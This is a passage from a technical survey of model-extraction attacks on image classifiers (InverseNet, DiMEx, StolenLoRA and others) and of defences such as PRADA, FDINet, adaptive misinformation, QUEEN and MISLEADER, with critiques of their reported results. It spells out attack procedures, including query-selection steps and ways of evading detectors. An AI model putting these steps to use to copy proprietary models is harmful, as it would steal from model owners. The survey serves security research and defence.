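The attack in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) queries the victim with public ImageNet pictures and trains a substitute on the probabilities the victim returns. A language model compares the names of ImageNet's classes with those of the victim's classes, and the attacker draws more pictures from the ImageNet classes whose names are closer in meaning to the victim's. With 100,000 queries, the substitute reached 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.0% for the victim. Zhu and colleagues call this setting data-free, although every query is a real photograph.

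The choice of pictures contributed little. Drawing them from ImageNet at random would have cost 0.37 points, and using CIFAR-100 instead would have cost 1.22. The training of the substitute seems to matter more. Probabilities from a modern network are usually close to 1 for one class, which hides how the victim ranks the others. Zhu and colleagues soften them by dividing the raw scores $z$ by a large number $\tau$, the temperature. The attacker never sees the raw scores but can get the same result from the probabilities:

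$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z}{\tau}\right) = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\ln(\operatorname{softmax}(z))}{\tau}\right).$$

As in DFME, the logarithms recover the raw scores up to a constant, which does not affect the softmax. For example, with $\tau = 10$ the probabilities 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 become 0.445, 0.293 and 0.262, so the substitute can learn from all three. The method needs accurate probabilities, so it does not work against a victim that returns only labels.

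Zhu and colleagues also ran their attack with data from the victim's own domain and half as many queries. On CIFAR-10 it reached 95.5% accuracy, only about one point more than with ImageNet pictures. Knockoff Nets reached 91.6% with the same in-domain data and number of queries, so the training method mattered more than the choice of data on this task. On CIFAR-100, which has finer classes, similarity still mattered, with in-domain data giving 78.4% and ImageNet pictures 72.3%. However, the results of Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that even a copy this accurate may fail to reproduce about half of the victim's mistakes.

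## Realistic queries from inversion and pretrained generators

An attacker without suitable photographs can try to make realistic ones. Researchers have drawn on the victim classifier's answers, which may reveal what its training data looked like, and on public image generators already trained on huge collections of photographs.

### Reconstructing the training pictures

Model inversion is an attack that reconstructs likenesses of a classifier's training data from its outputs. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *INVERSENET*, use these likenesses as queries. Their attack starts from a pool of public pictures and needs only hard labels:

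1. Spend 45% of the query budget on pictures that cover the pool well, chosen by a K-centre rule, and train a first substitute on the answers.
2. Use this substitute to find the pictures that need the largest change before their label flips, and spend another 45% on those.
3. Train an inversion network that takes the victim's answer as input and outputs a picture.
4. Ask this network for a picture of each class, make many variants by cropping, rotating, blurring and adding noise, and spend the last 10% on them. Then retrain the substitute.

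The inversion network learns to reconstruct a picture from the victim's output for that picture. To get a likeness of the second of five classes, the attacker feeds the network (0, 1, 0, 0, 0).

The network never sees the victim's training data, though. If its loss is the squared difference between pixels, its best output for a hard label is the average of the public pictures to which the victim gave that label. Suppose three public pictures are labelled "stop" and have brightness 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 at some pixel. The network's best output there is 0.5, regardless of what real stop signs look like. The victim's labels affect the output only by determining which pictures are averaged.

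This is why the second step looks for pictures that the classifier labels with high confidence, which lie far from the boundary. They are more typical of their class, so their average should be a better likeness. With 10,000 queries, using them instead of random pictures lowered the squared error of the reconstructions by 29% on MNIST and 5% on GTSRB, but by less than 1% on CIFAR-10. InverseNet is therefore designed for similarity and does not try to query near the boundary.

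After 10,000 queries with hard labels, the substitutes agreed with the victims on 93.2% of test images for MNIST, 86.1% for GTSRB and 75.4% for CIFAR-10. They beat Knockoff Nets, ActiveThief and the Jacobian attack at every budget tested. But the reconstructed pictures contributed little. In a separate test with 4,000 queries for each of the other two sets of pictures, raising the number of reconstructed pictures from 1,000 to 4,000 improved agreement on CIFAR-10 by one point and slightly lowered it on MNIST and GTSRB. Leaving them out lowered agreement by about two points. Raising the first set of public pictures from 1,000 to 4,000 improved agreement on CIFAR-10 by 6.4 points.

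The results of the two experiments don't agree well. On GTSRB, the separate test reached only 75.2% with 12,000 queries, 11 points less than the main experiment reached with 10,000, and the different split of the query budget hardly explains the gap. Even so, most of InverseNet's success seems to come from well-chosen public photographs.

### What a pretrained generator contributes

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise from pictures. To generate a picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step, while a text prompt steers the result. Stable Diffusion, the family of models that most of these attacks use, does this in a latent space, where a picture is represented in a compressed form called a latent. In version 1.5, a latent has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. A decoder then turns it into a picture of 512 × 512 pixels, which has 786,432 values.

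A pretrained diffusion model gives the attacker realistic pictures before the first query, whereas a generator trained from scratch starts by producing noise. Each picture also comes with a label that requires no query, because a prompt for "cat" usually produces a cat. But the diffusion model has no information about the victim. If the victim was trained on small, badly cropped cats, a large cat in the middle of the picture is a poor match for that data. The picture is also unlikely to lie near the decision boundary, because the model is trained to produce what the prompt describes, and few classifiers would mistake the resulting cat for a dog. In the experiments of Oliynyk and colleagues, 45,000 diffusion images gave at most 79% fidelity.

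Labels taken from the prompts also make it harder to tell what the attacker has stolen, because a substitute trained on generated cats and dogs can classify real ones without any help from the victim. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, report results that separate the contribution of the prompt labels from that of the victim's answers. They generated 200,000 images with prompts such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and trained a substitute on the prompt labels before querying the victim.

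On CIFAR-10, the substitute reached 80.6% accuracy with no queries. With 5,000 hard labels it reached about 81.5%, only about one point more, and with 200,000 it reached 87.9%. The victim's accuracy was 93.9%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 87% for 5,000 queries, which doesn't fit its figure of 84.2% for 10,000.) Soft labels helped far more. With 5,000 of them, accuracy was 88.8%, higher than with 200,000 hard labels. The victim's answers also helped more on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 45.5% with no queries to 60.5% with 150,000 hard labels.

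Shi and colleagues compare their attack with DisGUIDE, which reached 12.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries. DisGUIDE's networks started from random weights, so the gap between the two attacks mostly measures what the diffusion model had already learned. When they skipped the training on prompt labels and used the generated pictures only as queries, accuracy fell to 47.9%, still far above DisGUIDE's result. This figure is a better estimate of what realistic queries achieve by themselves.

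The share of adversarial examples that fooled the victim rose quickly during the first five passes of training on prompt labels, before any query. It then gradually fell, although the substitute's accuracy on test pictures kept improving. An attacker who wants adversarial examples may therefore gain nothing from longer pretraining.

### Searching the latent space

Prompts give the attacker only rough control over the pictures. The attacker can instead search the latent space, changing the numbers from which the generator makes a picture and using the victim model's outputs to decide which changes to keep. This search can stay among inputs that look like pictures, whereas a search in pixel space, like that of BAM, starts with noise and mostly stays there.

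*Black-Box Ripper* (2020) describes an early attack of this kind. It runs an evolutionary search like BAM's, but on the latents of a generator trained on other data. For a latent $z$, the search minimises

$$V(z) = \sum_i \big(p_i(G(z)) - y_i\big)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the victim's probability for class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the class the attacker wants and 0 for the others. If the attacker wants the first of three classes, an answer of (0.9, 0.1, 0) gives a value of 0.02, and (0.5, 0.5, 0) gives 0.5. The search therefore moves away from the boundary and towards pictures that the victim classifies with confidence.

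The DiMEx attack (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) searches in the opposite direction. It addresses what Thesia and Suthar call the cold-start problem, in which a generator with random weights wastes thousands of queries on noise before it produces anything useful. A classifier assigns a label to every input, so they overstate the problem when they argue that the victim's boundary is undefined for such noise. Noise queries worked well on house numbers, but they rarely work that well, and an attacker with only 2,000 queries can't use many of them on noise.

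DiMEx uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 without changing its weights and looks for latents whose pictures give the victim's answer a high entropy. (ActiveThief uses the same measure, but on the substitute's answers.) The attacker can't compute the victim's gradient, so DiMEx uses Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the entropies measured so far. The model predicts the entropy at untested points and how uncertain each prediction is, and a rule based on both picks the next point to test. Bayesian optimisation works poorly with 16,384 variables, so DiMEx searches over a much shorter vector $\theta$ and computes the latent as

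$$z = A\theta,$$

where $A$ is a random matrix that stays fixed during the attack. For each latent it picks, the attacker adds small random changes to make a cloud of similar latents, decodes them all and sends the pictures to the victim. All the answers become training data for the substitute, and the entropy at the centre of the cloud updates the Gaussian process. The cloud is meant to show the slope of the boundary around a point, not just its position.

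The search has two likely weaknesses. It tends towards points where many classes meet, as BAM's search does. A fixed matrix also confines the centres of the clouds to one thin slice of the latent space, which limits how varied the pictures can be.

Thesia and Suthar tested the attack on five tasks. The victims were ResNet-34 models pretrained on ImageNet, and the substitutes were ResNet-18 models. STL-10 is a set of larger photographs in ten classes. The table shows percent agreement with the victim for hard labels, in the order DiMEx, DFME, Knockoff Nets.

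| Task | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 52.1 / 35.6 / 45.2 | 81.5 / 75.2 / 68.4 | 92.4 / 94.1 / 91.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.5 / 25.1 / 35.4 | 68.9 / 62.3 / 55.2 | 83.1 / 85.2 / 79.2 |
| GTSRB | 55.4 / 38.2 / 42.1 | 86.3 / 82.1 / 75.4 | 96.1 / 97.2 / 96.8 |
| STL-10 | 45.2 / 12.4 / 41.5 | 71.4 / 35.6 / 62.1 | 80.8 / 79.4 / 81.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.0 / 5.0 / 15.0 | 45.0 / 18.0 / 35.0 | 59.4 / 40.0 / 55.0 |

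DiMEx leads on all five tasks at the two smaller budgets, but DFME passes it on three of them at 100,000 queries. This would make sense if the diffusion model mainly saves queries early on, while a generator trained against the victim can adapt to it given enough queries.

However, the figures for DFME are hard to believe. DFME needs probabilities to estimate gradients, and when Pei and colleagues tested it with hard labels on CIFAR-10, it barely beat guessing even after 250,000 queries. Shi and colleagues measured an accuracy of 10.5% after 5,000. Thesia and Suthar report that it agrees with the victim on 62.3% of test images after 10,000 queries and 85.2% after 100,000, but they do not explain why their figures are so much higher. If their substitutes were pretrained, that might account for some of the difference, but it would also raise DiMEx's results.

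DiMEx has the same difficulty with hard labels. If the victim returns only a class name, the measured entropy is zero for every picture and can't guide the search. The entropy of the labels within a cloud could be used instead. For example, if six of ten pictures were labelled "3" and four "8", it would be 0.67. But the published algorithm uses only the victim's answer for the centre. Agreement at 2,000 queries was 8 to 17 points higher with soft labels than with hard ones, while DFME gained only 4 to 9 points. This is consistent with the search needing probabilities to work properly, although probabilities also help to train the substitute.

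The DiMEx paper does not compare its search with sending pictures decoded from random latents, without search, at the same query budgets, so all of the method's early lead could come from the diffusion model. Pictures generated from plain prompts may work as well or better. A pretrained substitute in Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments reached 67.1% fidelity on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 prompted pictures, while DiMEx reached 41.5% with 2,000 queries. This comparison is rough because the victims and training differed.

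Thesia and Suthar also do not check whether Stable Diffusion's training data contained pictures from the five test sets, all of which are public. They cite earlier work showing that diffusion models can reproduce their training images, so the possibility is a real one. (Their paper proposes a defence against DiMEx as well.)

### Prompts written by a language model

Owners often adapt a large public model, the backbone, to a new task without retraining all of it. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze the backbone's weights and train only small matrices added to some layers. For a layer with 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights, a rank-4 addition has 2 × 4 × 768 = 6,144 weights, about 1% as many. An attacker who knows the backbone can download it and then needs to learn only the added matrices.

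Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *StolenLoRA*, attack such models with generated pictures. The attacker needs the names of the victim's classes. A language model turns each name into many prompts that specify the subject, background, pose, lighting and style, and a fast version of Stable Diffusion draws one picture per prompt. The detailed prompts address the lack of variety that Oliynyk and colleagues found with simple prompts.

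In the random variant, the attacker sends all the pictures to the victim and trains on the answers. In the other variant, which aims to save queries, the attacker first trains a substitute on ten pictures per class, using the prompt labels instead of querying. In each round, the attacker generates 1.5 times as many candidates as they plan to send. If the substitute predicts the class named in a candidate's prompt with at least 95% confidence, the attacker keeps the prompt label and sends no query. The attacker treats the other candidates as uncertain and sends those with the lowest confidence to the victim. The substitute then trains on both the pictures that kept their prompt labels and those the victim labeled.

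During training, the method also refines the labels. It replaces each label $q$ with a mixture of the old label and the substitute's current prediction $p$:

$$q_{\text{new}} = \mu\,q_{\text{old}} + (1-\mu)\,p.$$

With $\mu = 0.9$, a label of (1, 0) and a prediction of (0.3, 0.7) give a new label of (0.93, 0.07). If the substitute's predictions keep differing from the label, the label gradually moves towards them. This makes sense for prompt labels, because the generator sometimes draws the wrong thing. But the method also updates the victim's answers this way, which can only hurt an attacker who wants fidelity.

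The victims were large image networks (vision transformers) pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a bigger version of ImageNet, and adapted to five tasks. Wang and colleagues ran each attack twice, once with the victim's backbone and once with a different one. The table gives accuracy in percent after 10,000 queries with soft labels. The attacks by Orekondy and colleagues (Knockoff Nets) and by Zhu and colleagues drew real pictures from three million captioned images.

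| | Birds (CUBS-200) | Objects (Caltech-256) | Indoor scenes | Food | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 88.1 | 94.5 | 85.5 | 91.1 | 98.7 |
| *Same backbone* | | | | | |
| Knockoff Nets | 71.0 | 85.7 | 79.2 | 82.5 | 76.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 71.9 | 82.4 | 81.4 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| StolenLoRA, random | 75.4 | 87.6 | 82.4 | 79.0 | 93.7 |
| StolenLoRA, uncertain | 73.2 | 89.3 | 82.6 | 80.6 | 87.5 |
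| *Different backbone* | | | | | |
| Knockoff Nets | 6.8 | 41.3 | 41.8 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 17.6 | 48.2 | 55.9 | 40.6 | 48.3 |
| StolenLoRA, random | 45.7 | 51.8 | 59.2 | 43.2 | 59.3 |
| StolenLoRA, uncertain | 50.1 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 44.5 | 61.2 |

The paper's headline success rate of 96.6% is the substitute's accuracy on indoor scenes divided by the victim's accuracy. No experiment in the table measures fidelity, which is how often the substitute's predictions match the victim's.

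The choice of backbone matters more than the choice of attack. Even Knockoff Nets reached 71.0% on birds with the victim's backbone, but it reached only 6.8% with the other one. The random variant of StolenLoRA lost about 30 points on the same task. Part of the drop probably occurred because the second backbone was a weaker starting point, having been trained on the smaller ImageNet to fill in hidden parts of pictures, without class labels. Testing a third backbone, as strong as the victim's but trained separately, would show how much sharing the backbone helps.

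Generated pictures helped most with the different backbone, which itself contributed the least. With that backbone, the random variant beat Knockoff Nets on all five tasks, by 10 to 45 points. The language model accounts for part of this advantage. When Wang and colleagues removed it, the random variant lost 5 to 12 points on birds and indoor scenes.

Selecting uncertain pictures improved accuracy on every task with the different backbone, by 13 points on Caltech-256 and by 1 to 6 points on the others. With the same backbone, it lowered accuracy by two points on birds and six on flowers. The variant also trains on extra pictures that it never sends to the victim, so the gains may not come from the choice of queries.

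With the same backbone, hard labels reduced the random variant's accuracy on birds from 75.35% to 67.00%. With a different backbone, the effect varied, and accuracy on Caltech-256 rose from 51.75% to 56.69%. Wang and colleagues suggest that hard labels kept the substitute from overfitting the generated images.

They also measured how close the pictures were to the victim's training data, using the Fréchet inception distance. This compares the statistics of a standard network's representations of two sets of pictures, and is lower when the sets are more alike. For birds, it was 2.1 for the generated pictures and 51.4 for those of Knockoff Nets. But a lower distance did not guarantee a better copy. On food, the distances were 19.5 and 50.0, yet Knockoff Nets produced the more accurate substitute with the same backbone.

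As with DiMEx, the evaluation lacks a comparison with a substitute trained on the same generated pictures using only their prompt labels, which would show how much the victim's 10,000 answers added. The results of Shi and colleagues suggest that these answers could add little for hard labels and easy classes, but bird species are harder to generate correctly, so the victim's corrections may matter more there. Wang and colleagues do not report whether the generator's training data included pictures from the five public test collections, which is worth checking because the distance for birds is very low.

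### Adding noise to generated pictures

*StolenLoRA* relies on the generator to produce difficult pictures. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts with easy ones and pushes them towards the boundary. Its prompts specify a single object in a realistic style with a clear background, and it discards every picture that the victim does not assign to the intended class.

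For each class, the attacker then picks one of the remaining pictures and sends the victim a batch of copies with random noise added. If the victim gives every copy the original label, the attacker adds the batch to the training set and repeats with more noise, stopping when a copy gets a different label. Finally, the attacker removes pictures for which the victim's outputs are statistical outliers.

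The boundary this procedure finds may not be useful. Adding noise to a picture of a cat makes it noisier without making it look more like a dog, so the label changes where the victim no longer classifies the picture as a cat. The method also discards the batch that crosses the boundary and keeps only copies with the original label, so the substitute never trains on the victim's labels for images on the other side.

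Discarding pictures that the victim mislabels has a similar effect. Ye and colleagues argue that the remaining set carries traces of the victim's errors because it lacks those pictures. But a substitute learns an error more directly from an example of it, so an attacker who wants fidelity would keep the mislabeled pictures with the victim's labels.

The next table shows agreement with the victim in percent. The last column comes from an attack that sent only random pixels or, for text, random words.

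| Task | With added noise | Without | Random inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8 | 96.2 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.7 | 68.0 | 37.6 |
| Skin cancer, two classes | 89.2 | 80.4 | 83.8 |
| News topics | 87.7 | 79.1 | 75.6 |
| Film reviews | 80.3 | 71.4 | 60.9 |

Augmentation improved agreement on every task, by almost 13 points on CIFAR-10, but it also took more queries. For CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues list 250 generated and 6,000 augmented pictures per class. The attacker has to query the victim for each picture, which makes 62,500 queries with augmentation and 2,500 without. With augmentation, raising the number of generated pictures from 150 to 300 per class also increased accuracy from 71.5% to 82.3%. The experiment can't show whether noisy copies are better than the same number of new pictures, or than ordinary flips and crops.

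On skin cancer, the only medical task, generated pictures without augmentation did worse than random pixels. With two classes, a copy can reach a high score from very little information, so the 89.2% is less impressive than it looks. The poor result without augmentation also suggests that generators may work badly on specialised subjects, where an attacker without data would need them most.

Ye and colleagues at least acknowledge that the generator's training data may have included the public test datasets. They therefore built a new test set from video frames, using three YouTube videos of dogs, three of birds, and four videos of cats that they recorded themselves. The substitute agreed with the victim on 88.3% of these frames, which makes it less likely that the attack depends on the generator having memorised the test images. But the generator had certainly been trained on many other pictures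 of cats, dogs and birds, and frames from ten videos vary much less than ordinary photographs. A harder test would use a subject that is rare on the internet, such as defects in one factory's parts, where a class name gives little information about what to draw.

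## How defenders detect and blunt such queries

Each of the two demands on an attacker's queries gives the owner of the victim model a sign to look for. Queries that differ from the victim's data stand out among ordinary users' inputs. Queries aimed at the decision boundary cluster in a region where ordinary users are usually thought to send few inputs. The owner can respond to either sign by raising an alarm or changing the model's answers. Most clients are honest, so a defence also has to be judged by how it affects them.

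### Distances between one client's queries

The best-known detector, PRADA, comes from the paper that introduced random targets and iterated steps for Jacobian augmentation. Distances between random points in a bounded space nearly follow a bell curve, and Juuti and colleagues expect the same of an honest client's queries. An attacker who alters samples by a fixed step produces the same distance repeatedly, which puts a spike in the curve. For example, if a Jacobian step changes all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1, the copy is always $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ away from its original.

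PRADA processes each client's queries in four steps:

1. Find the victim's label for the new query and measure the distance to the nearest stored query with that label.
2. Add the distance to the client's list. Store the query too, unless it is very close to one already stored.
3. Once the list holds more than 100 distances, drop the outliers and compute the Shapiro–Wilk statistic $W$, which is near 1 for a bell curve and lower for other shapes.
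4. Raise an alarm if $W$ is below a threshold $\delta$.

A higher $\delta$ catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. To measure the false alarms, Juuti and colleagues simulated 30 honest clients that each sent 6,000 queries, and counted the blocks of 50 queries that contained an alarm. The table shows how many queries each attack made before PRADA detected it.

| Victim and $\delta$ | False alarms | Line searches | Jacobian steps | Random targets, iterated | Random colour |
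|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | – |
| Road signs, 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Road signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Road signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, one group excluded | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

The attackers who altered real pictures began with 100 pictures of digits or 430 of signs, so most alarms came soon after the first synthetic query. The line searches began only after 5,000 random queries.

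PRADA missed one attack at the two lower thresholds because the distances between the attack's queries happened to resemble those between natural road signs. A threshold of 0.94 caught the attack but caused many false alarms for the group of clients that the table excludes. These clients imitated a car that photographs the same sign 30 times as it approaches, which is the intended use of a road-sign classifier. Juuti and colleagues concede that PRADA may not be reliable in every deployment. Even the 0.6% false-alarm rate is high for a busy client, because 6,000 queries make 120 blocks, which would cause about 0.7 false alarms on average.

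### Inputs from outside the domain

PRADA compares a client's queries only with one another, so it doesn't check whether they suit the victim's task. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli and colleagues check this by training a second classifier to separate the victim's data from ImageNet pictures. It classifies each query by itself. The table shows how well it recognised new ImageNet pictures sent by an attacker. The last column gives the detection rate of a simpler rule that flags any query the victim classifies with low confidence, set so that 95% of legitimate queries pass.

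| Victim's task | Attack queries detected | Honest queries passed | Detected by low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease | 99% | 99% | 5% |
| Road signs | 99% | 99% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% | 33% |
| Bird species | 93% | 93% | 39% |
| Objects (Caltech-256) | 63% | 56% | 13% |

The detector's results were almost the same on pictures from OpenImages, so it had not merely learned to recognise ImageNet. It did badly on Caltech-256, where 42% of the classes also appear in ImageNet.

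If one query in 100 comes from an attacker, about four in five of the CIFAR-10 detector's alarms are false, despite its 96% rate. Per 100 queries, it flags on average 0.96 attack queries and 3.96 honest ones. A defender therefore does better to pool many queries from a client before acting.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, do this with a measure they call feature distortion. For each class, they select training pictures that the victim classifies with high confidence, and use them as anchors. When a query $x$ arrives and the victim assigns it to class $c$, they compare the network's internal representation of $x$ with that of each anchor $x_{c,j}$ of the class, at several layers $l$:

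$$I_j^{\,l} = \lVert F^l(x) - F^l(x_{c,j})\rVert.$$

For CIFAR-10, 100 anchors and five layers give 500 distances per query. A small network uses these distances to classify the query as normal or suspicious, and the client's score is the share of suspicious queries in a batch. The next table compares FDINet with PRADA on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Attack | PRADA, 500 queries | FDINet, 500 queries | FDINet, 50 queries |
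|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian steps | 100 | 91 | 89.9 |
| Random targets | 100 | 93 | 93.1 |
| Knockoff Nets | 28 | 90 | 80.3 |
| ActiveThief | 39 | 92 | 82.0 |
| DFME | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| *False alarms* | 36 | 0 | 1.7 to 4.1 |

PRADA flagged honest clients more often than it flagged Knockoff Nets. It was designed to detect the artificial spacing of altered samples, which a random selection of natural photographs doesn't have. Yao and colleagues also report that PRADA detects nothing with 50 queries, which is inevitable because its test starts only after 100.

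FDINet's reported figures are probably too favourable. Its small network learns from examples of suspicious pictures, and for three of the four tasks these came from the same public collection as the queries of Knockoff Nets and ActiveThief, although the individual pictures differed. For face recognition, the examples came from a different collection, and FDINet still detected 84% and 97% of these two attacks with 50 queries.

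The false alarm rate has a more serious problem. In the road-sign test, the Knockoff Nets queries were photographs of road signs from another collection, and FDINet detected all of them. But Juuti and colleagues had used Belgian road signs to simulate honest clients of a classifier trained on German ones. A real customer may well use a different camera or live in another country, and the reported rate of 0% on this task doesn't show how FDINet would treat such a customer.

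### When the attacker's pictures fit the task

Atli and colleagues argue that every defense that detects attacks by the domain of the queries fails against a realistic attacker. An attacker who knows the victim model's task can collect suitable pictures from public datasets, search engines or data vendors. If these pictures follow the same distribution as those in honest queries, any rule that judges the pictures will flag attack queries and honest queries at the same rate.

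The argument holds when the attacker's data is a perfect match, but the match is usually only approximate. Pictures from CINIC-10 were good enough to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier closely, yet FDINet detected most batches of them. Defenders can use the mismatch to detect attackers, but this also flags honest users whose pictures are slightly unusual.

A defender who can't tell attack pictures from honest ones individually can still look at the order in which they arrive. Thesia and Suthar propose the Hybrid Stateful Ensemble as a defence against their own DiMEx attack. A stateful defence keeps information about a client's earlier queries. This is a sensible way to counter DiMEx, which sends groups of closely related pictures and uses the answers to choose the next group, so the sequence may look odd even if every picture looks ordinary. A convincing test would have to include honest clients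 who also send runs of similar pictures, like those of the approaching car that caused problems for PRADA.

Every detector that relies on a client's history also has to know which queries belong to the same client. Atli and colleagues consider such detectors unlikely to catch an attack spread over many identities. They note that stricter authentication, limits on the rate of queries and large advance payments all make the service worse for honest customers. (Their own detector avoids the problem because it keeps no history.)

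Yao and colleagues try to link the identities instead. They use a statistical test to compare the feature distortions of two suspicious clients, and treat the clients as partners if it finds no significant difference. They report an accuracy above 91% in a simulation with 100 clients, 2 to 20 of whom worked together. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing which pairs of clients it covers. If it covers all 4,950 pairs, a detector that never accused anyone would be right at least 96% of the time, because 20 partners form only 190 pairs. If it covers only pairs of partners, it doesn't measure false accusations. The test also had difficulty distinguishing Knockoff Nets from ActiveThief when both used the same public pictures, so it could mistake two unrelated clients for partners.

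### Wrong answers for unfamiliar inputs

Blocking a client on weak evidence is drastic, so some defenders change the answers instead. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, return the victim's real answer $f(x)$ when its highest probability $p_{\max}$ is above a threshold $\tau$. Below the threshold, the client receives the output of a second model $\hat f$, trained to be wrong. The full rule is

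$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{1000(p_{\max}-\tau)}}.$$

With $\tau = 0.7$, a query with $p_{\max} = 0.71$ gets an $\alpha$ of about 0.00005 and a query with 0.69 gets 0.99995, so in practice the rule is a switch. It can catch both kinds of telltale query, since the victim's highest probability is low near the boundary and often low for unfamiliar pictures. However, the victim gives some unfamiliar pictures a high probability, as the poor detection rates for low confidence in the table above show. Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore also train the victim to give every class the same probability on a set of unrelated pictures.

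On a dataset of 17 kinds of flower, this defence cut the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets substitute to 14.3%. An earlier defence, which distorts the answers to all queries, left the substitute at 63.6% for about the same loss of accuracy to honest users. That loss was considerable, with the victim's own accuracy falling from 98.2% to 91.1%. Elsewhere, the paper reports reductions of up to 40% in the substitute's accuracy for a loss of under 0.5% to honest users.

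Raising $\tau$ catches more attack queries but also more honest ones, and average accuracy doesn't show which users are harmed. Suppose 2% of honest inputs fall below the threshold, and the victim would have labelled half of these correctly. If the second model gets them all wrong, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, but users with difficult inputs now get a wrong answer every time. For a photograph of a sign in fog, an answer of "stop, 0.6" would have been more useful, because it is probably right and the low confidence score shows that it might not be.

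### Falsified answers for central queries

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, consider queries near a class centre the most dangerous. On MNIST, they found that classifiers trained on pictures close to the class centres were more accurate than those trained on pictures far from them. This is compatible with the argument for boundary queries, because they measured accuracy on ordinary digits, for which a roughly placed boundary is good enough.

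QUEEN maps the victim's internal representation of each picture to a point in the plane. For each class, it draws a circle around the centre $c$, with the average distance $\bar d$ of the training pictures as its radius. Every query $z_i$ inside this circle that is at least $r$ away from those already recorded adds to the client's total for the class:

$$C = \frac{r^2}{\bar d^{\,2}} \sum_i s_i^2, \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{2}\operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\frac{\lVert z_i-c\rVert-\bar d}{\bar d}\right).$$

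The weight $s_i$ falls from 0.92 at the centre to 0.5 at the edge, and $C$ is roughly the share of the circle that the client has covered. If $r$ were a hundredth of $\bar d$, a client would need over 2,300 separate queries in one class to reach the threshold of 0.2 that Chen and colleagues used.

Beyond the threshold, QUEEN falsifies the answers to sensitive queries so that training on them makes the substitute worse. The owner trains several small models to estimate what the thief's substitute would predict. If $p$ is their average prediction and $v$ the victim's true answer, the client receives

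$$\tilde y = 2p - v,$$

or the closest valid set of probabilities in direction. Suppose $v$ gives "stop" 0.9 and $p$ gives it 0.7. An honest answer would pull the substitute up by 0.2, while the falsified answer of 0.5 pulls it down by the same amount. If $p$ were 0.6, the falsified answer would be 0.3, and in a two-class task the label itself would change. Queries outside the circle get distorted probabilities from the start but keep their label.

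A substitute trained directly on these answers did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10. But other attacks ignore the probabilities or try to reconstruct the true ones, so a defence should be judged by its result against the most effective attack. The table gives the highest accuracy any substitute reached, in percent, with the victim's own accuracy in brackets.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Caltech-256 |
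|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 (92.7) | 66.7 (76.1) | 80.8 (82.4) | 83.6 (86.8) |
| Labels only | 85.2 (92.7) | 61.4 (76.1) | 76.5 (82.4) | 76.0 (86.8) |
| Adaptive misinformation | 86.9 (90.2) | 65.0 (74.5) | 78.8 (80.2) | 82.7 (84.2) |
| QUEEN | 84.2 (90.0) | 58.4 (74.2) | 70.2 (80.7) | 72.4 (83.2) |

QUEEN was the strongest of these defences on every dataset. On the bird dataset, it lowered the best substitute's accuracy by six points more than returning plain labels did. On CIFAR-10, the difference was only one point, and honest users lost 2.7 points of accuracy. Returning plain labels deprives users of the probabilities but never makes the victim's answer wrong.

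Adaptive misinformation did far worse in Chen and colleagues' tests than in its original paper. They trained the victim models on a different set of unrelated pictures (house numbers for the CIFAR tasks), which may have weakened the defense, but they also tested it against stronger attacks.

QUEEN's total depends on how much of the circle a client's queries cover, and ordinary queries fall inside the circle too. An honest customer who stays long enough will cover as much of it as someone copying the model. Accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't show how QUEEN would affect such a customer over the years.

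### A model that is harder to copy

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, accept the objection to detection by domain. Modern models learn from broad public data and attackers may hold equally broad collections, so they give up telling clients apart. They replace the victim with a new model $d$ that should be as useful as the original $f$ but harder to imitate, and give everyone its answers. The objective is

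$$\min_d\,\max_s\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),d(x))\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \tilde P}\big[\ell(s(x),d(x))\big].$$

The first term keeps $d$ close to the original model on the training data $P$. The second rewards $d$ for differing from a simulated thief $s$, a model trained to imitate $d$ on altered training images $\tilde P$. The alterations are ordinary crops, flips, distortions and colour changes. Training alternates between a few steps that move $s$ towards $d$ and one step that updates $d$ to balance both terms. $\lambda$ sets how much usefulness the owner will give up for protection.

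The owner trains several such models with different architectures and returns the average of their probabilities. Cheng and colleagues expect this mixture to be harder to copy, because earlier work found that substitutes copy less well when their architecture differs from the victim's. The defence doesn't require client history or a list of suspicious inputs.

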